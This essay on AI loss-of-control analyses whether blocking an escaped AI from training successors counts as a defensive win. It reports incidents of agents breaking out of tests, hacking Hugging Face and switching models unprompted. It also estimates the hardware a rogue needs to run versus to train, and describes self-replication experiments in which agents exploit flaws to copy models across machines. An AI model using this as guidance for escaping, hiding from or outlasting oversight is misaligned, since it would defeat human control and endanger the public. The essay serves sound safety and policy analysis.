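# Whether capping a rogue AI at its current capability counts as a defensive win

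## What does it mean to cap a rogue AI, and what would count as a win?

A rogue AI is an AI that acts outside the control of any person or organisation, on computers its developer does not oversee. Capping it means preventing it from training a more capable model to replace or extend itself, though it may keep running. Whether a cap counts as a win matters because it may be impossible to delete every copy of an escaped model. One view is that a cap is enough, because the defenders (the developers, governments, companies and aligned AI systems working to limit the harm) keep improving their own AI while the rogue falls further behind. The opposing view is that a system stuck at the capability it had when it escaped could still break into computer networks, manipulate people or help someone make a biological weapon.

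Suppose a leading model's files leave its developer's datacentre. A month later, several hundred copies are running, some on servers rented under false names, some on hijacked office machines, and some on hardware that nobody can find. Defenders shut down the copies they can trace, but new ones appear. Suppose also that the defenders can deny the rogue any large cluster of specialised chips, because the owners of such clusters check every customer and a hidden cluster would soon be found. The rogue then keeps running, but as the same model it was when it left.

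*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* recounts a scenario exercise in Washington, D.C., that ended in a similar situation. The players responded to an openly rogue AI by unplugging servers all over the world. This took them a few months, and by then a very capable system was "hiding out on a few computers here and there". They judged that they had lost. That is only the players' opinion, and the game differed from a cap in two ways. The surviving system was a superintelligence, far above human ability, and the players had also switched off the AI systems that might have competed with it. Their verdict may not apply to a rogue held at a lower level and facing defenders whose own AI still runs.

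A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who holds a copy of them can run the model. Training is the computation that produces or changes the weights, and inference is running the finished model to get output. Compute is the processing hardware, and the time on it, available for either job. A cap is conceivable because inference needs far less hardware at once than training a frontier model does. A rogue AI might find enough scattered machines to run its copies but still have nowhere to train a successor, meaning a more capable model that would replace or extend it.

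Capping is meant to stop the large training runs that would produce a successor, so it could succeed even if the rogue AI still made minor adjustments to itself through small training jobs. For example, *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, includes fine-tuning (a short further round of training) in what would follow a theft of a model's weights, with the aim of removing the model's safety training. Such fine-tuning changes the weights without necessarily making the model more capable.

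### Breaking out of a test and getting away with the weights

News reports in 2026 used "escape" for events that call for different responses. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates four types: breaking in (entering other people's computers without permission), breaking out (getting out of the confines set by the developer), full escape and insider infiltration. AI systems had done the first two by October 2026. Sourbut described the other two as still hypothetical, though perhaps close.

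An agent is a model that works through a task with tools such as a command line or a web browser. In a breakout, an agent gets past the limits of its test environment while still running on its developer's servers. This happened at OpenAI in 2026, when agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the incident. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) groups it with incidents at Anthropic under one headline about models escaping internal testing.

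An agent that breaks out can do damage anywhere the internet reaches, but its developer can still stop it by shutting down the servers. That may be harder than it sounds. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that strong AI systems run across many computers, so they can't be shut down at a single point. Companies are therefore building layers of defence that detect suspicious behaviour, halt agents and cut off the resources they run on. All of these depend on the company owning the machines.

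Once someone, or the model itself, has copied the weights elsewhere, that assumption fails. Redwood Research calls any copy running without its safety measures a "rogue deployment" and distinguishes internal ones, inside the developer's datacentre, from external ones, on hardware the developer does not control. The developer can shut down an internal deployment reliably, if expensively, because it knows where the hardware is and could, in the extreme, destroy the datacentre. It has no equivalent option for copies at unknown locations, and capping is a candidate response to those.

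The external case may be less likely than the internal one, because weights are large files and a simple limit on how much data may leave a datacentre could make their theft easy to detect. Redwood Research is optimistic about such measures and therefore suspects that internal deployments may be the bigger problem. The likelihood of theft affects how often anyone would need a cap, but we can infer little from it about how well a cap would work after the upload limits had failed.

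Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) also warn, in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that containment may not work if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. Large computing clusters are the most important resource for a cap, so a cap comes too late if defenders start checking customers only after the rogue AI has rented a cluster or taken over a company that owns one.

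### What a cap holds still

Freezing a rogue AI "at its current capability" could mean limiting any of at least three things: the model's weights, the number of copies running, or what the whole system can achieve. Blocking successors places a direct limit only on the weights, and it limits improvements to them more than other changes.

The number of copies depends on how much compute the rogue can get for inference. A thousand copies can attempt a thousand thefts in the time one copy takes to attempt one, even though each copy is no more capable than before. Redwood Research considers compute one of the crucial differences between rogue deployments, and imagines amounts ranging from the leftovers of an authorised job of 100 GPU-hours (GPUs are the chips that train and run most models) to most of a datacentre. Even ten GPUs for one hour might allow thousands of consecutive actions, enough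 to look for a more lasting foothold. A cap on training does not prevent any of this unless the defenders also restrict the smaller machines.

What the whole system can achieve also depends on the tools the model can call, the notes it has stored, its money and accounts, the people who do things for it, and any other models it can reach. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition of "AI system" that includes prompts and searchable databases as well as the weights. It treats "affordances", the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, separately from the system's capabilities. A system that steals an administrator's password becomes more dangerous even though its weights haven't changed.

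A rogue AI could change even its weights without a training run of its own, by switching to a different model. Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, reports that Irregular, a lab that tests AI security, found agents replacing the model they ran on without being told to by a human.

A cap on capability also leaves a rogue AI free to spread. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) classifies hostile AI systems by how strategically capable they are and how deeply they have embedded themselves in infrastructure. The worst case is a system that is both highly capable and deeply embedded. A highly capable system that has only just escaped, and still depends on computers the authorities can identify, is briefly vulnerable. The weaker types are an isolated nuisance and, more troublesome, a swarm of self-copying agents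 spread over cloud servers and consumer devices. Each agent in the swarm is unsophisticated, but eradicating them all is difficult because they are numerous and readily copy and conceal themselves. A capped rogue of moderate ability could become a swarm of this kind.

Capping is therefore weaker than what Gruetzemacher calls containment, which lets the rogue survive but requires the defenders to take away its freedom to operate by acting on the datacentres, networks, robots, factories and power supply it depends on. A cap acts only on large clusters in datacentres. Gruetzemacher argues that lifting containment before the defenders have neutralised the threat puts everyone back at the beginning. The same is true of lifting a cap, which has to last as long as any copy of the weights exists.

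Redwood Research's examples of catastrophes an AI might cause after getting free include amassing power, launching nuclear weapons, starting a war, and building superintelligence. Stopping a rogue AI from training successors directly hinders it from building superintelligence. How much this helps prevent the other catastrophes depends on what the model can already do and whether defenders get better at stopping it.

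### Four standards of success

The published definitions of "loss of control" give little help in deciding whether a cap has succeeded. Gruetzemacher adopts the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which is that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. A capped rogue that nobody can remove would meet that definition whether it did nothing in a given year or killed a million people. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) defines the term by the operator's inability to prevent, constrain or revert outcomes that nobody wanted. A capped rogue fits this definition awkwardly, because the defenders have constrained it in one respect and failed in the others.

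Stix and colleagues come closer to what is needed by grading outcomes on two axes: severity, which is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, which is how hard the harm is to interrupt. From twelve scenarios in the literature, they derive three degrees. "Deviation" covers harm that is relatively easy to contain and falls below the economic threshold that the US government uses for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction. They say that none of these boundaries is exact. Severity and persistence should also be judged separately when assessing a cap, because a rogue AI that nobody can remove might do only minor damage for decades, or might do its worst damage in a single week.

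Four standards of success follow from taking these possibilities apart.

*No takeover* means that the rogue never gains lasting control over how human societies govern themselves, whether directly or through people who serve it, and does not cause human extinction. This standard is broader than avoiding "strict" loss of control, because Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment from their study as too uncertain to classify. It would not be met if everyone survived but people could no longer decide anything important.

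A win requires *no mass casualties*, meaning that the rogue neither kills very large numbers of people nor substantially helps someone else do so. Helping counts because an AI with no body or laboratory may do the most harm by assisting a person who has both. A single attack that killed thousands would clearly violate this condition, and the argument over capping does not depend on exactly where the threshold lies below that.

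One standard for a win is *declining harm*, meaning that the rogue does less damage over time, measured in deaths, money stolen or services disrupted. People who hope defenders will pull ahead are largely hoping for this trend. It is also the easiest standard to misjudge, because harm can decline from a terrible starting point, and several quiet years may mean either that the defences are working or that the rogue is waiting.

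*Removal* means that no copy is running and no stored copy remains from which the rogue could restart. A cap cannot meet this standard by itself. At best, it allows time for other measures that might. Removal would also be hard to confirm. Gruetzemacher describes a rogue that splits its weights among many consumer devices and leaves behind a small program that follows the news and restarts the model when reports suggest that the authorities have relaxed. Until then, the defenders could not tell whether the rogue was dormant or gone.

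Meeting a higher standard does not guarantee meeting the lower ones. Defenders might delete the last copy of a rogue AI a month after it helped kill a hundred thousand people, which would achieve removal without preventing mass casualties. The two sides of the dispute also don't always have the same standard in mind. People who call a cap a win are often thinking of takeover, because a rogue would probably need to outgrow its opponents to take over. Those who disagree are more often thinking of casualties, which the rogue, or a person it helps, could cause by succeeding once.

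Suppose a capped rogue AI guides a small group through making and releasing a pathogen, and two million people die. Governments keep functioning, the defenders' AI systems help develop a vaccine, and the rogue ends the year with no more power over human affairs than it had at the start. The defenders have won by the standard of no takeover but lost by the standard of no mass casualties. If the rogue manages nothing comparable in the following years, the defenders will also have met the standard of declining harm.

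## Why might blocking a successor be enough?

Supporters of capping expect a rogue AI to become less dangerous by staying the same while the world around it improves. Old computer viruses show how this can happen. A virus from 2005 still works exactly as its author wrote it, but few machines remain that it could infect. A capped rogue AI might go out of date in the same way. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

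1. Training a model more capable than today's best requires a very large amount of compute. (See *Would blocking successor training really hold its capability fixed?*)
2. A rogue AI can get only a little compute while defenders are hunting it, so it can't train a successor. (See the same section.)
3. The defenders keep improving their own AI systems. (See *Will the defenders' AI keep improving, and can it be used?*)
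4. The defenders' growing capability lead turns into protection against the harm the rogue could do. (See the sections on cyberattacks, persuasion and biological weapons.)
5. Therefore, a capped rogue AI matters less each month. (See *Does time favour the defenders, or should they try to remove the rogue?*)

If the claims about compute are right, the rogue stops improving, and if the claim about the defenders' AI is also right, it falls behind. Falling behind does not by itself make the rogue harmless, because it keeps the capabilities it already has. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that a lead provides protection, which is the step its supporters have explained least.

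### The 2024 exchange about self-copying AI

Segerie (2024) made much of this argument in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. It warned about AI systems that could copy themselves from computer to computer, earn money to pay for hardware and adapt to avoid shutdown. If a GPU costs $1 an hour to rent and the AI running on it steadily earns more, the profit pays for more GPUs and the number of copies grows exponentially. Segerie expected the number to level off eventually, but thought that by then the AI might resemble an endemic virus. He put the probability of a gradual, irreversible loss of control at 60% if such an AI could also hide successfully and resist shutdown.

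Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that he did not find the threat compelling. He argued that a self-copying AI would have to work at the fringes of society while people constantly tried to detect it and shut it down. To stay relevant, it would also have to improve itself as fast as the leading AI companies, "but with far fewer computational resources". If it grew enough to spend millions of dollars on compute, the authorities would have many ways to find it. Ngo limited this claim to models around human level or slightly above, and agreed that superintelligences could overcome all of these obstacles.

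He later compared the problem to North Korea's weapons programme. If the US and China each feared that the other would be first to invent a weapon far more destructive than nuclear bombs, North Korea might still be a problem, but a much smaller one, and it would fall further behind as the two leaders progressed. This is a good argument about priorities, but it is less reassuring about the danger from North Korea itself, which could destroy a city with its nuclear weapons however far ahead the US is.

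The replies largely accepted that a rogue AI would be short of compute. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed that self-copying was not a very compelling threat on its own, and worried mainly that rogue AIs might overtake the AI companies if the companies slowed down. Hjalmar Wijk, another researcher, thought it would be surprising if rogue agents could compete with legitimate developers that had many more GPUs. But he thought that even a concerted effort might fail to shut down every rogue AI of roughly human ability. Such an AI could recruit people to buy GPUs in shops, set up fake start-ups and divide itself into dozens or hundreds of cells with separate security arrangements. Wijk did not claim that it could do significant damage, which he thought would probably take more skill or resources than surviving.

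Other commenters doubted that the shortage would last. One pointed out that an AI good at hacking could steal compute, possibly more than the companies had. Another asked why it would need to improve itself if it could steal the companies' latest models.

Nobody in the exchange concluded that a rogue AI would be harmless once it had fallen behind. Segerie expected people to die, and Ngo replied that some deaths would be a very small harm compared with the benefits of AI. Ngo also thought the more plausible dangers involved expert-level or superhuman hacking, and he expected a significant gap between the ability to self-copy and hacking at that level. That gap has looked narrower since OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. A model that escaped now might already have the hacking skills that Ngo could treat as a separate problem in 2024.

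### How long would it take to catch up?

Xu and Shulman (2021), in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, imagine a company, Alpha, that spends a trillion dollars creating an AI called Alice, which then uploads a copy of itself to the internet. In a common story about AI takeover, Alice wins because it avoids the "alignment tax", the extra resources needed to make an AI do what its developers want. Xu and Shulman doubt this because Alpha would start with between 100 and 1,000,000 times Alice's resources.

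They compare Alice to an employee who goes rogue from a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million, a ten-thousandth of the fund's money. Even if unethical business methods let the employee gain on the fund by a factor of two each year, catching up would take about 13 years. In general, if the developer starts with *G* times the rogue's resources and the rogue gains on it by a factor of *r* each year, the time to catch up is

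ln *G* / ln *r* years.

With *G* = 10,000 and *r* = 2, this comes to 13.3 years. A commenter called Hoagy objected that ordinary investment returns would close the gap far more slowly. If the employee earns 10% a year and the fund earns 5%, then *r* is 1.10/1.05, or about 1.048, and catching up takes 198 years. (Hoagy's own answer was 189, which comes from rounding *r* to 1.05.) The same formula covers the whole range that Xu and Shulman give:

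| Developer's advantage at the start | Rogue gains a factor of two each year | Rogue grows 10% a year, developer 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 7 years | 99 years |
| 10,000 times | 13 years | 198 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 20 years | 297 years |

If the developer grows faster than the rogue, *r* is below 1 and the rogue never catches up. But all of these figures assume smooth growth, which fits an AI that accumulates resources gradually better than one that steals them. Hoagy noted that resources can move much faster when they come from outside, as when investors hand their money to a large fund manager. A rogue AI that emptied a cryptocurrency exchange would make a similar jump in a day.

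Xu and Shulman give this analogy mainly to show what it leaves out. The employee also knows trading strategies that other funds would pay for, and so may leave with closer to 10% of the fund's value than 0.01%. Alice likewise has its own weights, which a competitor of Alpha would want. Xu and Shulman suppose that a monopoly on models like Alice is worth one to three times Alice's trillion-dollar training cost, that a second seller would halve total profits, and that this seller would get 10% to 50% of the market. They conclude that the weights are worth between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion to the competitor. The low figure follows from their assumptions and would buy a great deal of compute. The high figure seems to omit the halving, and would be $750 billion with it included. Ben Pace, another commenter, suspected that competition would cut profits by much more than half.

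A serious objection to the claim that a hunted rogue has few resources is that it could offer its weights to a company or government in return for protection and hardware. The buyer might own the kind of datacentre that a cap is meant to keep out of the rogue's reach. The offer would lose value over time, though, because companies have little reason to buy an old model from a rogue once they can cheaply train one that is just as good. If defenders can prevent a deal in the first months, the weights become steadily harder to sell.

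Donald Hobson objected to measuring the contest in resources at all. Doing so assumes that a company securely owns a definite quantity of resources, that these grow only through slow reinvestment, and that the company can survive sabotage by a much poorer opponent. He thought all three assumptions were plainly false. Money that one party owns on paper can end up benefiting another, and the AI might use a single well-written message to redirect a weapon it could never have built.

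Daniel Kokotajlo agreed, and pointed to the conquistadors Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque, who defeated opponents with far more people. He added that Alice has some advantages of its own. The company must obey laws that Alice can ignore. The two sides also need different things to win, so Alice might gain from a global catastrophe that destroyed most of Alpha's advantage. And the copy of Alice still working inside Alpha might quietly undermine the company's plans. That last possibility would seriously weaken the case for capping, because the defenders would be relying on a copy of the rogue that might share its hidden aims.

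These objections are strongest when the rogue is much cleverer than its opponents, as Hobson and Kokotajlo assumed Alice would be. They apply less to a weaker rogue whose opponents have trustworthy AI that is just as capable. But whatever its ability, a rogue doesn't need to match its opponents' wealth to sabotage or persuade them. The catch-up times are therefore more useful for judging whether the rogue could outgrow the defenders than how much it could harm them.

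### How fast would the lead grow?

Training a model to any given level gets cheaper over time, but this need not let a rogue AI with a small budget overtake large developers. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) use this example in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* to explain why small developers may not overtake large ones. They distinguish the "access effect", where more people can afford a model of a given quality, from the "performance effect", where the same budget buys a better model. Large investors benefit from the performance effect too, so they reach each new capability first and can keep their lead while older capabilities spread.

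The longer version of the paper, by Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), expresses this in a short formula. Performance *p* depends on the money *i* spent on training compute:

*p* = *f*(*i*)

Here *f* combines hardware prices with the efficiency of training methods. As both improve, *f* gives a higher *p* for every *i*, but a developer with a larger budget still gets a better model. The basic version assumes that budgets stay constant and that everyone benefits equally from better methods. In practice, large developers have increased their spending faster than others and may keep their discoveries secret, so the authors expect their lead to grow.

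Pilz and colleagues also assume that developers have access only to models they train themselves. A rogue AI violates this assumption because it starts at or near the frontier without having paid for its own training. Training a new model from scratch therefore gains it nothing until it can afford to train a better model than itself. The rates that Pilz and colleagues cite allow a rough estimate of how long this would take. Hardware performance per dollar has doubled about every two years, while better algorithms have halved the compute needed for image classification every nine months. Together, these trends cut the cost of reaching a given level about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, a rogue AI with a ten-thousandth of its developer's original budget would have to wait a little over seven years before it could afford to train its own equal.

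Faster progress in algorithms would shorten that wait, and image classifiers may be a poor guide to language models. The estimate also leaves out cheaper ways of improving existing weights. Still, it shows how cost alone might keep a rogue AI capped for years while defenders train one generation of models after another.

METR's "time horizon" is the best-known measure for estimating how much ground defenders might gain. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours. If one of them escaped and the trend continued, the best models would handle tasks ten times longer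 after one year and a hundred times longer after two.

The earlier pace was slower, with METR (2026) giving a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, or a little over threefold growth a year. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend after allowing for uncertainty in how long humans take. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. We can therefore be more confident about how fast the lead is growing on these tasks than about any particular model's horizon.

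There is also evidence that the companies that would supply the defenders' AI are speeding up. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research and ruled out extra compute as the explanation. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

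The finding supports the premise that defenders keep improving, but it casts some doubt on the premise that progress needs large amounts of compute. If AI researchers can speed up progress without more chips, a rogue with many copies of itself might do useful research too. However, Anthropic's AI could test its ideas on the company's existing chips, while a rogue on scattered machines would be limited to much smaller experiments.

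### Why a longer time horizon isn't protection

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that equal multiples of time horizon are not equally hard to achieve. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. A tenfold longer time horizon does not mean that the model is ten times better, let alone that people are ten times safer.

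The tasks also differ from the work of defending something. They cover only programming and AI research, as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out, and the chart doesn't measure how likely an AI takeover is. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* goes through limitations that METR acknowledged in the original study: a program can score every task, few tasks punish mistakes, and none involves other agents. A defender, by contrast, faces an opponent who reacts to each new protection, and one mistake can do serious damage.

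METR has since added more open-ended tasks, on which models do worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Defenders may therefore gain more from a lead in finding software bugs, where a computer can check the answer, than from a lead in deciding which of a thousand warnings deserves attention.

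Agents also do worse on real work than on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. So OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time on tasks of a few hours, while the best public models do as well on METR's tasks of up to 27 hours. Both sets of figures show rapid improvement, but a defender who planned around the benchmark would overestimate what agents can do in real work.

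### When does a lead reduce harm?

A simple model helps to keep the defenders' ability apart from the protection they have actually put in place. Let *H* be the rate at which the rogue does harm, for example in deaths or stolen money per month. It depends on three things:

*H* = *h*(*C*, *N*, *D*)

Harm from a rogue AI rises with its capability, *C*, and the number of copies it runs, *N*. It falls with deployed defence, *D*, which is protection already in place, such as patched software, screened DNA orders and stockpiled protective equipment. A cap is meant to hold *C* fixed, but *N* can still grow.

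Suppose, for illustration, that harm is proportional to the number of copies of the rogue AI divided by the strength of deployed defences. If defences improve by half in a year while the number of copies doubles, harm rises by a third, even though the rogue is no more capable. If the number of copies grows by only 20%, harm falls by a fifth. So a capped rogue matters less each month only if defences improve fast enough to outweigh any increase in copies.

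The defenders' own capability isn't in the formula because it doesn't directly affect harm. Even if their AI found every flaw in a hospital's computers, the rogue could still break in until someone fixed them. A better model matters when it leads to more deployed defence, which someone may have to pay for, approve, manufacture or install. AI may speed up design enormously but these other steps only a little.

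Pilz and colleagues suggest that developers could use their lead to sell security tools that detect and respond to attacks by weaker models, or tools that recognise disinformation. Even if the best models stopped improving, large developers could run many more copies than their opponents. But the paper also gives reasons this could fail. Companies may have little incentive to build defences unless governments pay for them, and protecting people from manipulation might mean monitoring their private messages. In some fields, attack may be so much easier than defence that a better model doesn't help enough. In the paper's example, a highly capable protein-prediction model can't easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one.

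How well a lead converts into protection therefore depends on the kind of harm. Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, compare attack and defence in a world where many powerful AI systems exist, some of them hostile. They call their ratings speculative, and the ratings are judgements rather than measurements:

| Domain | Who has the advantage now | What defenders could deploy | What might hold them back |
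|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Strongly the attacker | Rapid detection of outbreaks, vaccines and treatments made in many places | Attackers may create pathogens faster than anyone detects them |
| Cyber | Moderately the attacker | Automatic patching, software with mathematical proofs of correctness | Slow adoption, new flaws appearing |
| Information, at scale | Unclear, perhaps the attacker | Tools for checking claims and spotting manipulation | False claims may spread faster than corrections |
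| Persuasion of individuals | Unclear | AI advisers that warn people about manipulation | The advisers may not work reliably |
| Physical | Depends on the situation | Surveillance, stronger infrastructure, rapid response | Slow procurement, unfamiliar weapons |
| Economic | Uncertain | Aligned AI doing the work a rogue could earn money from | The rogue can earn money illegally |

Barten and Martin consider AI powerful enough to attempt a takeover, so their analysis may make the attacker look stronger than a capped rogue would be. The obstacles in the last column matter even for weaker attackers. A hospital that takes months to install a patch remains exposed to old models as well as new ones. By comparison, defenders with better AI could take some of the rogue's legal income fairly quickly, because customers can hire the better system, but this wouldn't stop the rogue from stealing.

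Defenders also have to obey the law. A private company running a defensive AI may have few legal options outside its clients' own computers, and a police AI could act only within its own country and only after someone had broken the law. The rogue can use any server it can hack. But Barten and Martin credit defenders with some advantages, including legal access to money, public credibility and cooperation from the authorities. These are most useful where protection requires many organisations to act together, as in tracing a rogue's servers or distributing a vaccine.

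Several imperfect defences can add up to a good one when an attack has to get past all of them. They don't help if the rogue can choose a domain they don't cover. Barten and Martin propose a "single domain theorem", under which the whole defence fails if attackers can win in any one domain that is sufficient for takeover. The same reasoning applies to mass casualties. Excellent software security would not prevent deaths from an engineered pathogen if the rogue could help someone make it without attacking a protected computer.

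## Would blocking successor training really hold its capability fixed?

A cap relies on the difference between the hardware needed to train a frontier model and to run one. To gauge that difference, suppose a model has 10 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte per parameter, the weights fill 10 terabytes. That is large but realistic, since Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, mentions estimates of more than 5 trillion parameters for some frontier models.

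### How much hardware does each job need?

A standard AI server contains eight GPUs. If these are H100s, a common Nvidia datacentre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, one server has 640 gigabytes. Sixteen servers could barely store the weights, and twenty would leave some memory for computation. Twenty servers would draw about 200 kilowatts, at roughly 10 kilowatts each, which is about as much as 160 American homes.

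Models read and write text in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. By a rough calculation in the 2024 exchange about self-copying AI, those servers could produce about 15,000 tokens a second, assuming that the model uses a quarter of its parameters for each token. If one agent needs 50 tokens a second, a single set of weights could run 300 agents at once.

Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. Training takes about six, because the computer must also work out how to adjust the parameters. A full training run therefore needs roughly

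6 × *P* × *T* operations,

where *P* is the number of parameters active for each token and *T* is the number of tokens in the training data. In this example *P* is 2.5 trillion. If *T* is 50 trillion, which is an assumption, the total is 7.5 × 10²⁶ operations. The twenty servers manage about 7.5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need 10¹⁰ seconds, or 317 years. They would also run out of memory, since training has to store several more numbers for each parameter. Finishing in 100 days would take nearly 1,200 times as much hardware:

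| | Running the model | Training it in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 20 | about 23,000 |
| GPUs | 160 | about 185,000 |
| Power | 200 kilowatts | about 230 megawatts |

The power figure is in line with a 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute. They put the largest training runs at more than 100 megawatts and found that this was more than doubling each year, which would mean over 200 megawatts in 2026. Newer chips do more work per kilowatt, but this helps with both jobs, so the ratio between them changes much less.

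Controls on chips and power can prevent a rogue AI from training a frontier model from scratch, but they can't be relied on to stop it from running. Defenders have a reasonable chance of denying it the 185,000 GPUs and small city's electricity supply it would need for training, but little chance of keeping it from finding 200 kilowatts somewhere in the world to run on. Smaller models are even harder to stop, since one with 27 billion parameters can run on a single GPU that draws less than half a kilowatt.

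A rogue could try to get around this by spreading a training run over the internet. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, this way in 2024, using machines on three continents and a trillion tokens of data. By the formula above, that took 6 × 10²² operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the total in the example. Later runs of this kind have been bigger. But spreading out the work doesn't reduce the number of operations needed, and it usually leaves some chips idle while they wait for data from other machines. It mainly makes the run harder to find for defenders who look for one enormous building. Defenders who track chips would still have 185,000 of them to look for.

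Better algorithms are a more serious problem in the long run. If they halved the compute needed every nine months, as they did for image classifiers, and the rogue learned of every improvement, then after about seven and a half years its twenty servers would have enough computing power to train the example model in 100 days. Frontier models would be more capable by then, but the rogue would no longer be strictly capped.

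### What did the replication experiments find?

In October 2026, Anthropic published experiments on whether an AI could survive without a datacentre. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) focused on cheap household devices that connect to the internet, because these often have poor security and nobody can switch them all off from one place.

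The researchers began by buying 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for Gemma 4, a 26-billion-parameter model from Google, so they gave each box a few of the model's layers, and each box passed its results to the next. The model worked, but at only 0.39 tokens a second, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer takes 43 minutes. The researchers had divided up the model themselves, so the test showed that the hardware was good enough but not that an AI could set it up.

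In another experiment, a 9-billion-parameter model had to set up a second small model and get it running on nine types of hardware, from small circuit boards to desktop computers. It succeeded on eight. This matters because ordinary malware needs a programmer to adapt it to each new type of machine.

Finally, the researchers built a simulated network of eight computers and told an AI to spread across it. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run, reached all eight machines in four trials out of five and seven machines in the other. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* reports that most of the other models failed almost every time. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to carry them out in sequence. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match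 GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

However, GLM-5.2 installed a much less capable model, with 8 billion parameters, instead of copying itself. For the process to continue without GLM-5.2, the small model would have to do the spreading, and small models couldn't do this reliably.

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, complained that "the experiment was engineered to succeed". Nolan reports his reasons: the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, the programs were instructed to spread, and the target machines required no password. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who helped write a well-known study of the Mirai botnet (a network of hacked household devices that disrupted much of the internet in 2016), makes similar points in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*. He thinks that breaking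 into the test machines was trivial and that "self-replicating" is a misleading name for a model divided among many devices. He does expect self-replicating models eventually, but he expects AI mainly to make botnets cheaper to create rather than to give them new abilities.

These are good reasons to doubt that AI worms will soon spread to large numbers of people's televisions. They do less to weaken the argument that a capped rogue AI could keep running. That argument requires only that models work on modest hardware, and nobody disputes that the TV boxes ran Gemma.

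In May, the research organisation Palisade had run a test in which the AI did have to break in. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave agents a network of machines with four kinds of planted security flaws. An agent had to find a flaw, use it to get login details, and start a working copy of a model on the other machine, along with the agent's own instructions. Some copies then did the same to a new target.

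| Model running the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 33% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 6–19% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 0% |

Less than a year separates Opus 4 from Opus 4.6. In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues had tested five frontier models on the separate skills that self-replication requires and found that none was a credible threat. But Palisade's test had limits. Its Claude and GPT agents copied the weights of Qwen, an open-weight model, because they had no access to their own, and the planted flaws made the networks much easier to enter than a well-run company's. In *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Landymore reports that one critic compared the networks to "soft jelly".

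The size of frontier models is still an obstacle to self-replication. An expert in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly self-replicate for now, because it would need so much hardware. Moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored network would also attract attention. Storing the 10-terabyte model from the example above would take at least 2,500 TV boxes, even if they used their memory for nothing else, and the model would run far more slowly than Gemma did on 15 boxes.

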